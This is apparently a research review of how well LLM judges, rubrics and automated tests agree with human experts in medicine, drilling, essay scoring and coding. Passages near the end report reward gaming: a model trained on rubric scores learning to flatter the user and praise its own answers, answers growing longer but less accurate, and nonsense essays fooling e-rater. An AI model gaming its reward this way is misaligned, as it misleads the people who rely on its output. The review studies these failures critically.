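Even when experts write down part of their standard, the scoring rule can leave it out. For 30% of the criteria, the experts recorded which other criteria they depend on, since a wrong reading of a drawing can undermine every conclusion based on it. The score leaves out these links and adds up the criteria separately. An engineer might reject a report because its first measurement is wrong, while the report still earns points for its layout and its other figures.

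Both tests also used work for which a written standard was likely to be possible. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) has 1,346 professional tasks, with rubrics that mostly contain 15 to 40 criteria. It includes only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excludes those that depend on subjective preference. High agreement on such tasks is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate them, but it is weak evidence that agreement would be as high for breaking bad news to a patient, or for an essay that is brilliant for a reason nobody anticipated.

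Experts have written rubrics for the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI made public, and Singh and colleagues have used them to score one model's work. Researchers could now score pairs of deliverables with these rubrics and ask other experts which of each pair they prefer. If an expert prefers the higher-scoring deliverable about 71% of the time, the rubrics would predict that expert's choice as well as a colleague's opinion does. If the figure is much lower, the experts share a standard that even a long and careful rubric has missed.

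## Do model judges lack knowledge, instructions or examples?

A model judge that disagrees with experts may lack knowledge of their field, clear instructions, or examples of how they score. In an early comparison in 2024, Szymanski and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two AI answers to each of 25 client questions in their field. GPT-4, then a leading model, judged the same pairs of answers.

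| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and the experts | 68% | 64% |
| The experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Chance is about 50%, so without the instruction to act as an expert, GPT-4 scored only about halfway between chance and the experts' level. In their explanations, the experts pointed out inaccurate or potentially harmful advice that GPT-4 had overlooked. Lay users agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time, so its standard may have been closer to a client's than to a professional's.

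The study is too small to support much more than that. With 25 questions, 64% agreement means 16 matches, which is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 80%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert appears to have produced agreement on one more question in each field. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

The results also don't identify the cause. Suppose a judge gives a higher rating to a reply that advises a man who trains every day to fast. It may lack the knowledge that fasting can cause problems for someone who trains hard. It may have this knowledge but no instruction to consider what the client will do with the advice. Or it may take the risk into account but give it less weight than dietitians do, in which case it could learn their weighting only from examples of their scores. Telling the judge to act as a dietitian doesn't supply the missing knowledge, instruction or examples.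 At most, it leads the judge to use more of the knowledge it already has.

### Knowledge that a judge has but does not use

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested whether judges score differently after recalling what they know about a subject. Three leading models of late 2025 scored AI answers to 100 writing tasks, at first using a checklist for each task. In a longer procedure, each judge wrote down relevant knowledge, such as genre conventions and common mistakes, listed biases that might affect its scores, then drew up its own rubric and applied it.

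One task was to write a pitch to investors for a Chinese tutoring company. With the checklist, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3. Both praised its professional presentation, and neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. After the longer procedure, Claude's score fell to 6.5, and its comments cited the ban and financial figures that did not add up. GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7. Gemini gave it 9.9 again, saying that the pitch turned the government's restrictions into an advantage.

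The judges already had knowledge of the ban without being told about it, but they had failed to use that knowledge. Gemini's second score suggests that recalling a fact is not enough, since a judge also has to infer what follows from it.

Agreement between the judges, measured by correlation, rose by 0.22 on educational writing and by 0.27 on academic writing, but fell by 0.06 on literature. Song and colleagues attribute this difference to the shared professional standards in education and academic work, whereas readers of fiction can reasonably want different things. However, each field had only 12 to 19 tasks, and agreement across all tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. This could happen if the judges came to differ over which fields deserved generous scores.

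Song and colleagues conclude that the judges' original agreement was shallow and that recalling knowledge exposed this. But judges who write their own rubrics will probably agree less, however much they know. Agreement was more than twice as high when the researchers gave each judge the same five headings to fill in, such as content and style, as when each wrote a rubric independently. The study also had no human scores, so it can show that knowledge changes the judges' verdicts but not that it brings them closer to experts' verdicts.

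A judge can also have good knowledge of the field but lack information about the case. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the information given to judges on seven public tests. They used three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, and found that the information a judge was given mattered more than which judge was used. In some tests, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not been given the material the answers had to respect. The revised answers were worse than the originals on instruction following and question answering.

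Developers can fix this kind of knowledge gap with little effort, because about a tenth of the source material provided almost all the benefit. The gap also makes some comparisons with experts unfair, for example when a dietitian has a client's medical notes and the model has only the client's question.

### Instructions drawn from experts

Engineers on an oil rig write a daily report of what they drilled and what went wrong. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, by Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, tests judges of software that writes these reports from sensor data. In one example, the engineers' sentence described a 12¼-inch drilling assembly working between 6,213 and 6,401 feet, while the software's gave 12½ inches and 6,250 to 6,350 feet. A general reader might call these nearly the same, but an engineer would want to know why the hole had changed size.

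Benzine and colleagues compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one based on the experts' annotations. The detailed prompt listed eight weighted criteria, and half of the score depended on whether the two sentences described the same main operation. Larger models agreed with the experts much more closely when given the detailed prompt. Small models could not keep track of the numbers and technical terms, and the detailed prompt made their errors worse.

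Correia, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Automated Document Relevance Annotation for Information Retrieval*, found a similar split when judges decided which drilling reports were relevant to an engineer's search. A general prompt defined four levels of relevance. A specialist prompt told the model that it was an experienced well engineer, explained classes of terms such as equipment and incidents, and listed the terms from each class that appeared in the search and the report. GPT-4o's agreement with the main expert rose from a kappa of 0.17 with the general prompt to 0.33 with the specialist prompt, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.40 to 0.16. The kappa between two human experts was 0.70.

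With the specialist prompt, both models accepted far too many reports. GPT-4o found 94% of the relevant reports, but only 52% of those it accepted were relevant. GPT-4o-mini found 98%, but only 41% of those it accepted were relevant. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the models to treat a strong overlap in technical terms as a sign of relevance. A report can mention the right test on the right valve and still not help an engineer solve their problem. Specialist instructions can therefore include a crude rule as well as useful knowledge, and a model that follows the rule too closely will do worse than one that never saw it.

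### Clarifying a rubric without the experts

Judges may disagree about a criterion because its wording is ambiguous, so a developer could try to improve agreement by rewriting it. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) automated this process. Five model judges from three companies applied each part of a rubric to a sample of work. Another model then rewrote the parts they disagreed on most, using the judges' reasons and, where possible, examples of clear passes and failures. None of these steps used human scores.

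On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two judges. Rewriting the same number of less disputed parts had almost no effect, so the judges had disagreed most where the wording was ambiguous. But their agreement with the experts who had rated the summaries did not improve. It changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

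On HealthBench's medical conversations and on a set of everyday dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. The HealthBench test was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the rewriting model could identify where a rubric was ambiguous but not which meaning the human raters intended. Suppose the judges disagree about whether to count the diet reply's passing remark about fasting. Adding a sentence to the rubric that says passing remarks don't count would make the judges agree, but they would all be wrong if the dietitians do count such remarks. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear parts, then using a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those parts should mean.

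Some mistakes were unrelated to ambiguity about quality. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting of follow-up questions should fail, but then recorded it as meeting the criterion. The judge understood both the rule and the reply but was confused by the double negative. A developer could fix that by rewording the criterion, without consulting an expert.

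### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

Human raters often share an understanding of what each level means that is not in the rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch found that prompted judges were too severe on essays by learners of English. The rubric for these essays describes level 3 for grammar as "some errors in grammar and usage". The raters had trained on work by pupils learning English in the last years of school, so they probably judged the number of errors against what such pupils usually write. The model judges had only the rubric's wording and a note that level 5 meant "native-like facility".

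The three prompted judges matched the raters' grammar level on 2%, 4% and 19% of essays, while the raters matched each other on 50%. The judges did much better on cohesion, where the rubric names features a reader can point to, such as transitional words. They matched the raters on 36% to 45% of essays, and the raters matched each other on 45%.

Rao and Callison-Burch then raised all the judges' scores by one level. Across all the essay criteria, this increased the judges' accuracy to between 47% and 60%, about the same as the raters'. The judges had put many of the essays in roughly the right order but had scored them too low. More reasoning and more expensive models had not corrected this, so a lack of knowledge or ability is a less likely explanation.

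The same correction would not work everywhere. Two sets of chatbot replies came with an identical description of what makes a reply engaging. Raising the three judges' scores by one level increased their accuracy from about 25% to between 72% and 80% on one set, but reduced it from about 60% to about 40% on the other. The raters of the first set had given the top level much more often, perhaps because they compared each reply with the others in the set, which a judge that scores one reply at a time cannot do.

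Rao and Callison-Burch worked out these conventions after seeing the judges' errors, and call their account exploratory. It also doesn't explain why Perplexity's Decider, which was given the same rubric, needed no correction. A direct test would be to give the judges either sample essays for each level or a sentence about whom the raters had in mind. If the sentence worked as well as the essays, that would show that the convention is easy to write down and that nobody had thought to do so.

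### Fine-tuning on physicians' scores

Medicine provides the fullest test of whether examples help. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,217 scores from seven studies, in which eleven physicians graded answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Buckley and colleagues gave three leading models the studies' rubrics and compared the models' scores with the physicians'. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, and called the result PrecepTron.

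The table shows how often each judge's score was close to the physicians' score. A score counts as close if it differs from the physicians' by at most one point on the 0–5 scale for hospital and emergency diagnoses, or by at most 10% of the maximum score for the other tasks.

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
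| Diagnoses for published hospital cases | 87% | 74% | 83% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 30% | 28% | 68% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Decisions about treatment and tests | 71% | 84% | 80% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 75% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency diagnoses | 87% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

None of the three leading models reached the physicians' level on all five tasks, and none was consistently stricter or more lenient than physicians. Claude gave the hospital diagnoses an average of 71% of the available marks, while physicians gave 88%. But it marked the emergency diagnoses more generously than physicians did, so a developer could not correct both with one adjustment.

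Fine-tuning improved Qwen3-32B by 4 to 15 percentage points, using scored answers from only 2 to 46 cases per task. Buckley and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a small correction to its internal numbers. A language model stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The method leaves each matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

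$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Buckley and colleagues set $r$ to 16 and $\alpha$ to 32. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain only 160,000. Adjusting so few numbers, and training only briefly, makes the model less likely to memorise the examples or forget what it learned before. Each scoring scale has its own $B$ and $A$, so PrecepTron is a set of judges built on one model.

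Most of the physicians' scores were high, and a model can do well on such data by rarely giving a low one. Buckley and colleagues therefore repeated the rarer scores during training. In one comparison on the consultation notes, leaving out this step lowered the rate of close scores only from 79% to 77%, but it lowered weighted kappa from 0.72 to 0.51.

The largest gain was on the 19-point rubric, where PrecepTron's agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61% on other cases after it trained on 93 scored answers to just two cases. A model cannot learn much medicine from two cases, so it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. It probably learned from the examples how these physicians marked answers.

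### How close PrecepTron comes to a physician

PrecepTron matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other on three of the five tasks, but the comparison favours PrecepTron. Where physicians had settled on a final score, Buckley and colleagues compared PrecepTron with that score, whereas they compared physicians with each other using the scores given beforehand. The models in the Japanese study had the same advantage.

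PrecepTron also looks weaker when measured by weighted kappa. Fine-tuning raised its rate of close scores on emergency diagnoses from 87% to 91%, but lowered its kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. All three leading models had a higher kappa than PrecepTron on that task and on decisions about treatment and tests. PrecepTron had the highest kappa only on the hospital diagnoses, and tied with Gemini on the 19-point rubric. Fine-tuning made a small model competitive with much larger ones, but not clearly better.

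PrecepTron also learns one panel's standard. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the panel's preferences and biases, and suggest that researchers could use this by training one version on generalists' scores and another on specialists', then checking whether a published result depends on who did the scoring. Researchers could study lasting disagreement between experts this way with few resources, but they would not learn which group was right.

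### Examples in the prompt or in training

A developer can also put scored examples in the prompt, which is much simpler than fine-tuning. Buckley and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B, giving it five scored answers from the same training cases. Agreement improved on some tasks but fell from 76% to 67% on the consultation notes. They also used the training scores with a program called GEPA, which tries different prompts and keeps the one that produces scores closest to the physicians'. That was no more dependable, and agreement on treatment and testing decisions fell from 72% to 63%.

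These results do not show that examples must go into training to be useful. Five examples are far fewer than the 93 that PrecepTron trained on for the 19-point rubric, so the amount of evidence differed as well as the method. The comparison also involved only a 32-billion-parameter model, and the drilling studies suggest that smaller models make poor use of long, detailed prompts. A larger model might learn the physicians' standard from twenty scored answers in its prompt, but the three leading models were given the rubric without examples. Buckley and colleagues also did not fine-tune any of the leading models, which might have gained less than Qwen3-32B because they started closer to the physicians on most tasks.

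The drilling reports provide a second test of training on examples, with much simpler software. Correia and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on one expert's decisions about which reports were relevant. The best classifier had a kappa of 0.79 with that expert and 0.67 with a second expert whose decisions it had never seen. The kappa between the two experts was 0.70, so the classifier had learned something they shared as well as the first expert's habits.

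The trained classifiers lost most of their advantage on new searches. On F1, a measure that rewards finding the relevant reports without accepting irrelevant ones, the best classifier scored 0.86 on searches like those in its training. When Correia and colleagues left whole searches out of the training data and tested on those, a classifier scored 0.67, the same as GPT-4o with the specialist prompt and no training examples. The classifiers had learned a good deal about what was relevant to particular searches, but much less about what makes any report relevant.

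PrecepTron was tested on new cases, but always with a rubric it had trained on, so its results do not show how it would handle a new kind of task. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, argue that the usual tests of fine-tuned judges neglect practical matters such as how well the judges handle new questions. Buckley and colleagues advise anyone with a new clinical task to collect 50 to 100 scored answers, including some poor ones, and check the judge again.

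## Does matching experts' scores mean judging the same thing?

An automated judge such as e-rater can agree closely with experts by measuring proxies for quality. The agreement may weaken when the judge scores writers with different habits, such as scientists who have learned to write plainly, and it may break down once writers find out what the judge measures.

### Nonsense essays

The pupils whose essays Page's program marked seldom wrote nonsense, but Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it on purpose when ETS let him try e-rater. The New York Times described one of the essays in 2012. In it, Perelman blamed the cost of college on greedy teaching assistants, whose perks included private jets and starring roles in films. E-rater gave the essay a 6, the top mark.

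Two years later, Perelman and a group of students built the Babel generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates an essay of grammatical but meaningless sentences. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that a commercial scoring system gave a Babel essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6, with high marks for focus and meaning. Length, rare words and complex sentences accompany good writing when people are trying to say something, but a program can produce all three in a meaningless essay.

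ETS replied that e-rater does not check facts, and that students who could master Perelman's advice would be using the kind of thinking the test rewards. This is a reasonable answer about essays that people write themselves, but running Babel takes no such thinking. A better defence is that on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, a person also marks every essay, and a second person steps in if the first person's mark differs much from e-rater's. This protects the results, but only because people check the meaning.

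In 2018 ETS researchers built a filter that correctly separated all Babel-generated essays from genuine ones in their tests, though a filter built for one generator may miss essays from another. ETS had known for years that e-rater could be tricked. For a 2001 study it invited writing experts to try, and one earned a high mark by repeating the same text 37 times.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers use automated tests, which run the code and check that it behaves as intended, as an explicit proxy for quality. In open-source projects, the maintainers responsible for the code also read proposed changes before merging them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real projects, scores AI models by tests alone.

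In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared those scores with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failed changes to check whether the tests reject good work, which they rarely did. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

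For the adjustment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had in fact merged. They accepted only 68% of them, so METR treats 68% as a perfect score. METR puts the average gap at 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it, which implies that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. The adjusted score is then

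$$\frac{23\%}{0.68} \approx 34\%$$

which is 24 points below 58%. The result depends heavily on those 47 human changes. With so few, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers were also less erratic than the 68% suggests, since they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable.

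The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests are meant to catch the first two kinds of fault, but not the third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes did not solve the problem. Later Claude models mostly improved in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker in that area.

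METR also estimated the human working time of tasks that a model can complete half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports about 50 minutes when success is judged by the tests, but only 8 minutes when it is judged by the maintainers. These estimates are less stable because most of the tasks take people a similar amount of time.

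METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was released in September 2025.

### Newer models and stricter criteria

Test scores have risen since then. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 18 models solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they attempted. Two later projects examine the gap between tests and maintainers' standards, but they use written versions of those standards rather than maintainers' live decisions.

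*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took requirements from real code reviews and gave models one requirement with each bug to fix. In one task, the program had to raise an error for any unsupported data type and name the type in the error message. Of 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34%) broke the extra requirement. Every task allowed a natural-looking repair that broke the requirement, so the rate in everyday work may be lower. An unstated standard cannot explain these failures, because the models had the requirement in writing.

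In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked maintainers to turn their standards into criteria, which took more than 40 hours per task. One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output cannot detect the difference. The code failed the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function might affect only the first line.

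Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has newer and harder tasks. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, applies the criteria with tests and a language model, so these scores do not measure how often maintainers would merge the code.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests fail valid repairs for lacking details that the instructions never mention, and others pass incomplete repairs.

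### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Researchers can test a medical rubric by putting an error into an answer and scoring it again. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with three sets of medical questions, including HealthBench. One model answered each question, and another inserted a single error from a list of 13 types, such as a wrong dose or a dangerous drug combination. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80% of their reviews, they judged the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

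On all three sets, the original and altered versions most often received the same score. Farrow and colleagues count 1 when the original scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 when the altered version scores higher, so a rubric that doesn't distinguish the versions averages 0.5. HealthBench averaged 0.599. If half of the pairs had tied, the original would have scored higher in 35% and the altered version in 15%. An answer can score higher with an error in it partly because a judge's verdicts on vague criteria are unstable.

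Wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least, although the clinicians agreed unanimously that some of these errors mattered. If a criterion only requires an answer to recommend paracetamol, an answer that gives a hundred times the correct dose still meets it. The rubrics did better with errors their writers could foresee, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait a few days. Ties were also the most common result when Farrow and colleagues tried two other judges on HealthBench, which suggests that the rubrics were mainly at fault. A judge could therefore agree with physicians on every criterion and still give full marks to an answer that none of them would let a patient see.

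Farrow and colleagues then had a program search for evidence for each claim in 380 pairs with tied scores. It caught the inserted error in about 78% of the altered answers, but it also found unsupported claims in 55% of the originals. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong.

### High marks from forty words

Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron on physicians' scores, then used it to mark GPT-5's answers when GPT-5 was given only the beginning of a case. They measured the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fifty tokens is about 40 words, and a full published hospital case has about 1,600 tokens. All 50 hospital cases were too recent to have been in GPT-5's training data.

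With 50 tokens or fewer, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis among ten possibilities in 42% of the hospital cases. It also earned at least 80% of the marks on four of five questions about treatment and tests, three of them within the first ten tokens. These marks could reflect a weak rubric, a lenient scorer or real diagnostic skill.

The rubric was generous. When Buckley and colleagues gave credit only for a diagnosis among GPT-5's first three, its success rate fell from 42% to 14%, and to 12% when they counted only its first choice. The treatment questions often contained important clinical details, so GPT-5 had more information than the opening words of the case. In a third set of cases, the 19-point rubric gave marks for good reasoning as well as for the correct diagnosis.

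Lenient scoring explains less. PrecepTron was trained on scores from physicians who gave high marks, and Buckley and colleagues call one of the four hospital answers they print a borderline judgement. But in the other three, the correct diagnosis was, in its exact form, among GPT-5's first three diagnoses after only 10 to 30 tokens, and even a strict scorer would have to give credit for that.

GPT-5 therefore seems to have some real skill at this. Buckley and colleagues suggest that it matches a patient's age and a few symptoms to a typical case, as experienced doctors do. It named the right disease first in 12% of difficult cases after 40 words, which might be impressive in a physician, but the experiment did not give physicians the same 40 words. If they did equally well, it would simply mean that the first 40 words of some cases are enough to identify the disease.

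The high marks also don't measure an important part of diagnosis, the ability to abandon a first impression when later findings contradict it. Researchers could test this ability by keeping the opening of a case and rewriting the rest so that the diagnosis changes.

### Predicting a verdict without the answer

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the text of each criterion, without showing it the answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's success rates on passes and on failures, for which guessing would give 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers.

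A good judge's verdicts would be partly predictable too, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers will pass a criterion that requires advice to see a doctor, and few will pass one that requires the starting dose of a particular drug. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also tested whether the judge responded to changes in the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it.

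The judge passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. It was right about both answers in only 37.7% of pairs. It did worse when the answer stayed the same and the criterion was reversed, correctly changing its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the paired answers and the reversed criteria, so some of them may not have been true opposites. A leading model would probably do much better, but METR found in November that leading models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

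### When the score becomes the target

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This also rewards the judge's mistakes. Treat the judge's score as the expert's score plus an error, and assume that the two are independent and follow bell curves. If a developer selects answers for their high scores, the share of the improvement that an expert would also see is, on average,

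$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2} = r^2$$

where $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of the expert's scores, $\sigma_E$ is that of the errors, and $r$ is the correlation between judge and expert. With a correlation of 0.8, 64% of the improvement is real and 36% is error in the answers' favour. This applies only to choosing among ordinary answers. Training can produce answers unlike any that the developer used to measure the correlation, as Babel did with essays, and the real share may then be much smaller.

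Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate. Rubrics could easily have this effect, because they mostly give marks for things an answer includes and cannot list every false statement it might make. If each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 15 claims has a 26% chance. The longer answer will meet more criteria, and the rubric often won't cover the error, so training will favour longer answers.

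Huang and colleagues (2025) report a cruder form of gaming in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Their model learned to compliment the user's question and praise its own answer, so they added a rubric that penalised both.

Lu and colleagues try to find such weaknesses before anyone uses the criteria. Each FrontierCode task's author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer, submits deliberately bad code, and tightens any criteria that it passes. The author also writes a different valid solution to check that the criteria don't reject it. Training may still expose gaps that the author missed, because a model in training tries far more answers than one person can.

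### Experts use proxies too

People can also give high marks to nonsense. *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, 1973) describes an actor who lectured to psychiatrists, psychologists and other educators on game theory in medical education. He knew nothing about the subject, and his lecture was full of contradictions and invented words, but the audience mostly rated it favourably. They were responding to a confident and entertaining manner, which often accompanies knowledge. However, they were not specialists in game theory, and a mathematician might have objected within minutes.

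Programmers judge a code change partly by who wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise existing code, 146 reviewers were less willing to accept the change if AI had written it, and 21 were more willing. This preference may be sensible on average, but it penalises good AI-written code as well as bad. METR's maintainers did not know who had written each change, so the preference cannot explain their rejections.

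Maintainers often decide quickly, too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,105 changes in which AI agents tried to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of them and mostly gave no reason for their decisions. When the researchers re-ran some of the rejected changes, most of the claimed improvements failed, so the maintainers may often have been right without measuring anything. But *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) finds that many merged changes introduced new code-quality warnings, though they often removed old ones too.

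A merge is therefore also a proxy for quality. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) addresses this by checking who merged each change in a sample of 2,019 and whether anyone else had approved it. The study uses a natural experiment. A US export directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026, and the strongest model left to its users scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. If higher test scores led to more acceptable work, these users should have had fewer of their changes merged during the suspension, compared with developers who had never used Fable 5. The paper's overall conclusion is that higher-scoring models did not get more work done.

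Unlike e-rater, experts can notice when a proxy no longer goes with quality. Anyone who reads a Babel essay for its meaning will reject it, however long its words are. The GCSE examiners did something similar when they stopped to scrutinise an unexpected answer. Such scrutiny takes time and attention, and a maintainer who approves a change within minutes may have given it little of either. Experts also rely on different proxies, so a writer who impresses one examiner with fluent prose may not impress the next. But a writer who discovers a feature that a model judge scores too highly can exploit it in every answer the model marks.

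## What an automated judge must show before it replaces an expert

An automated judge can agree with experts on ordinary work while relying on proxies or missing rare faults. Before replacing an expert with one, an organisation therefore needs tests that would expose both problems. It also has to decide whose judgement the model should match.

### Whose judgement, on what question

The choice of expert can determine whether an automated judge looks accurate or lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and two independent clinicians assessed 50 AI answers to medical questions with missing information. The stricter clinician found 52% of the answers appropriate. The LLM judges' approval rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher, and adding judges did not make the verdicts more valid. A developer who recruited only the other clinician would have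 seen a smaller gap. The expert's seniority may also matter. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist scored AI answers lower than a trainee did on accuracy, completeness and empathy.

A judge that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six freely downloadable models as judges on German hospital documents. On a measure similar to kappa, the models' agreement with experts was between 0.62 and 0.87 when the models scored single summaries, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 when they chose the better of two. The two tasks used different documents, which may explain part of the difference.

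The experts and the judge also need the same information. A dietetics service might show three dietitians, each with at least five years' experience, only the client's question and the reply, and ask them whether the service can send the reply. Their decision is the target the judge must match. If the service later wants the judge to rank replies, it should test the judge again, because ranking is a different target.

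### Why agreement between experts is not a ceiling

People often assume that a judge cannot agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts each choose the better of two reports and agree 71% of the time, about the rate in GDPval. Assume that every pair has one right answer, that each expert finds it with probability $p$, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a$ is

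$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad 2a - 1 = (2p-1)^2$$

When $a$ is 0.71, $2p - 1$ is the square root of 0.42, or about 0.65, so each expert is right about 82% of the time. (The equation also allows 18%, for experts who are usually wrong.) A perfect judge agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right, so it would agree about 82% of the time, not 71%.

For a judge that is right with probability $q$, the rate of agreement with an expert is

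$$b = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \quad\text{which gives}\quad 2b - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

A judge that agrees with experts 66% of the time is therefore right roughly 75% of the time. One that agrees with them 75% of the time is right roughly 89% of the time, which is more often than the experts are.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. There may be no right answer for some pairs, in which case experts might be unanimous on 42% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Or all the experts might make the same mistake on a tenth of the pairs, perhaps by choosing the better-looking report, and make independent mistakes on the others. Either way, they could still agree 71% of the time:

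| Assumption | Agreement of a perfect judge with an expert | What 66% agreement says about a judge |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer, independent mistakes | 82% | It is right 75% of the time |
| Experts unanimous on 42% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | 71% | It gives the unanimous answer on 88% of the pairs that have one |
| Experts share a mistake on 10% of pairs, and the judge does not | 72% | It is right 87% of the time |
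| Experts and judge all share that mistake | 72% | It is right 63% of the time |

Agreement between experts is a true upper limit on a judge's agreement with them only in the second row. If a share $m$ of experts take the majority view on a pair, two of them agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. This is never more than $m$, the rate at which a judge that sides with the majority would agree with an expert. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem because a judge can score higher by copying them. A judge that copied the experts' shared mistake and was otherwise perfect would agree with them 82% of the time, ten percentage points more than a judge that was always right.

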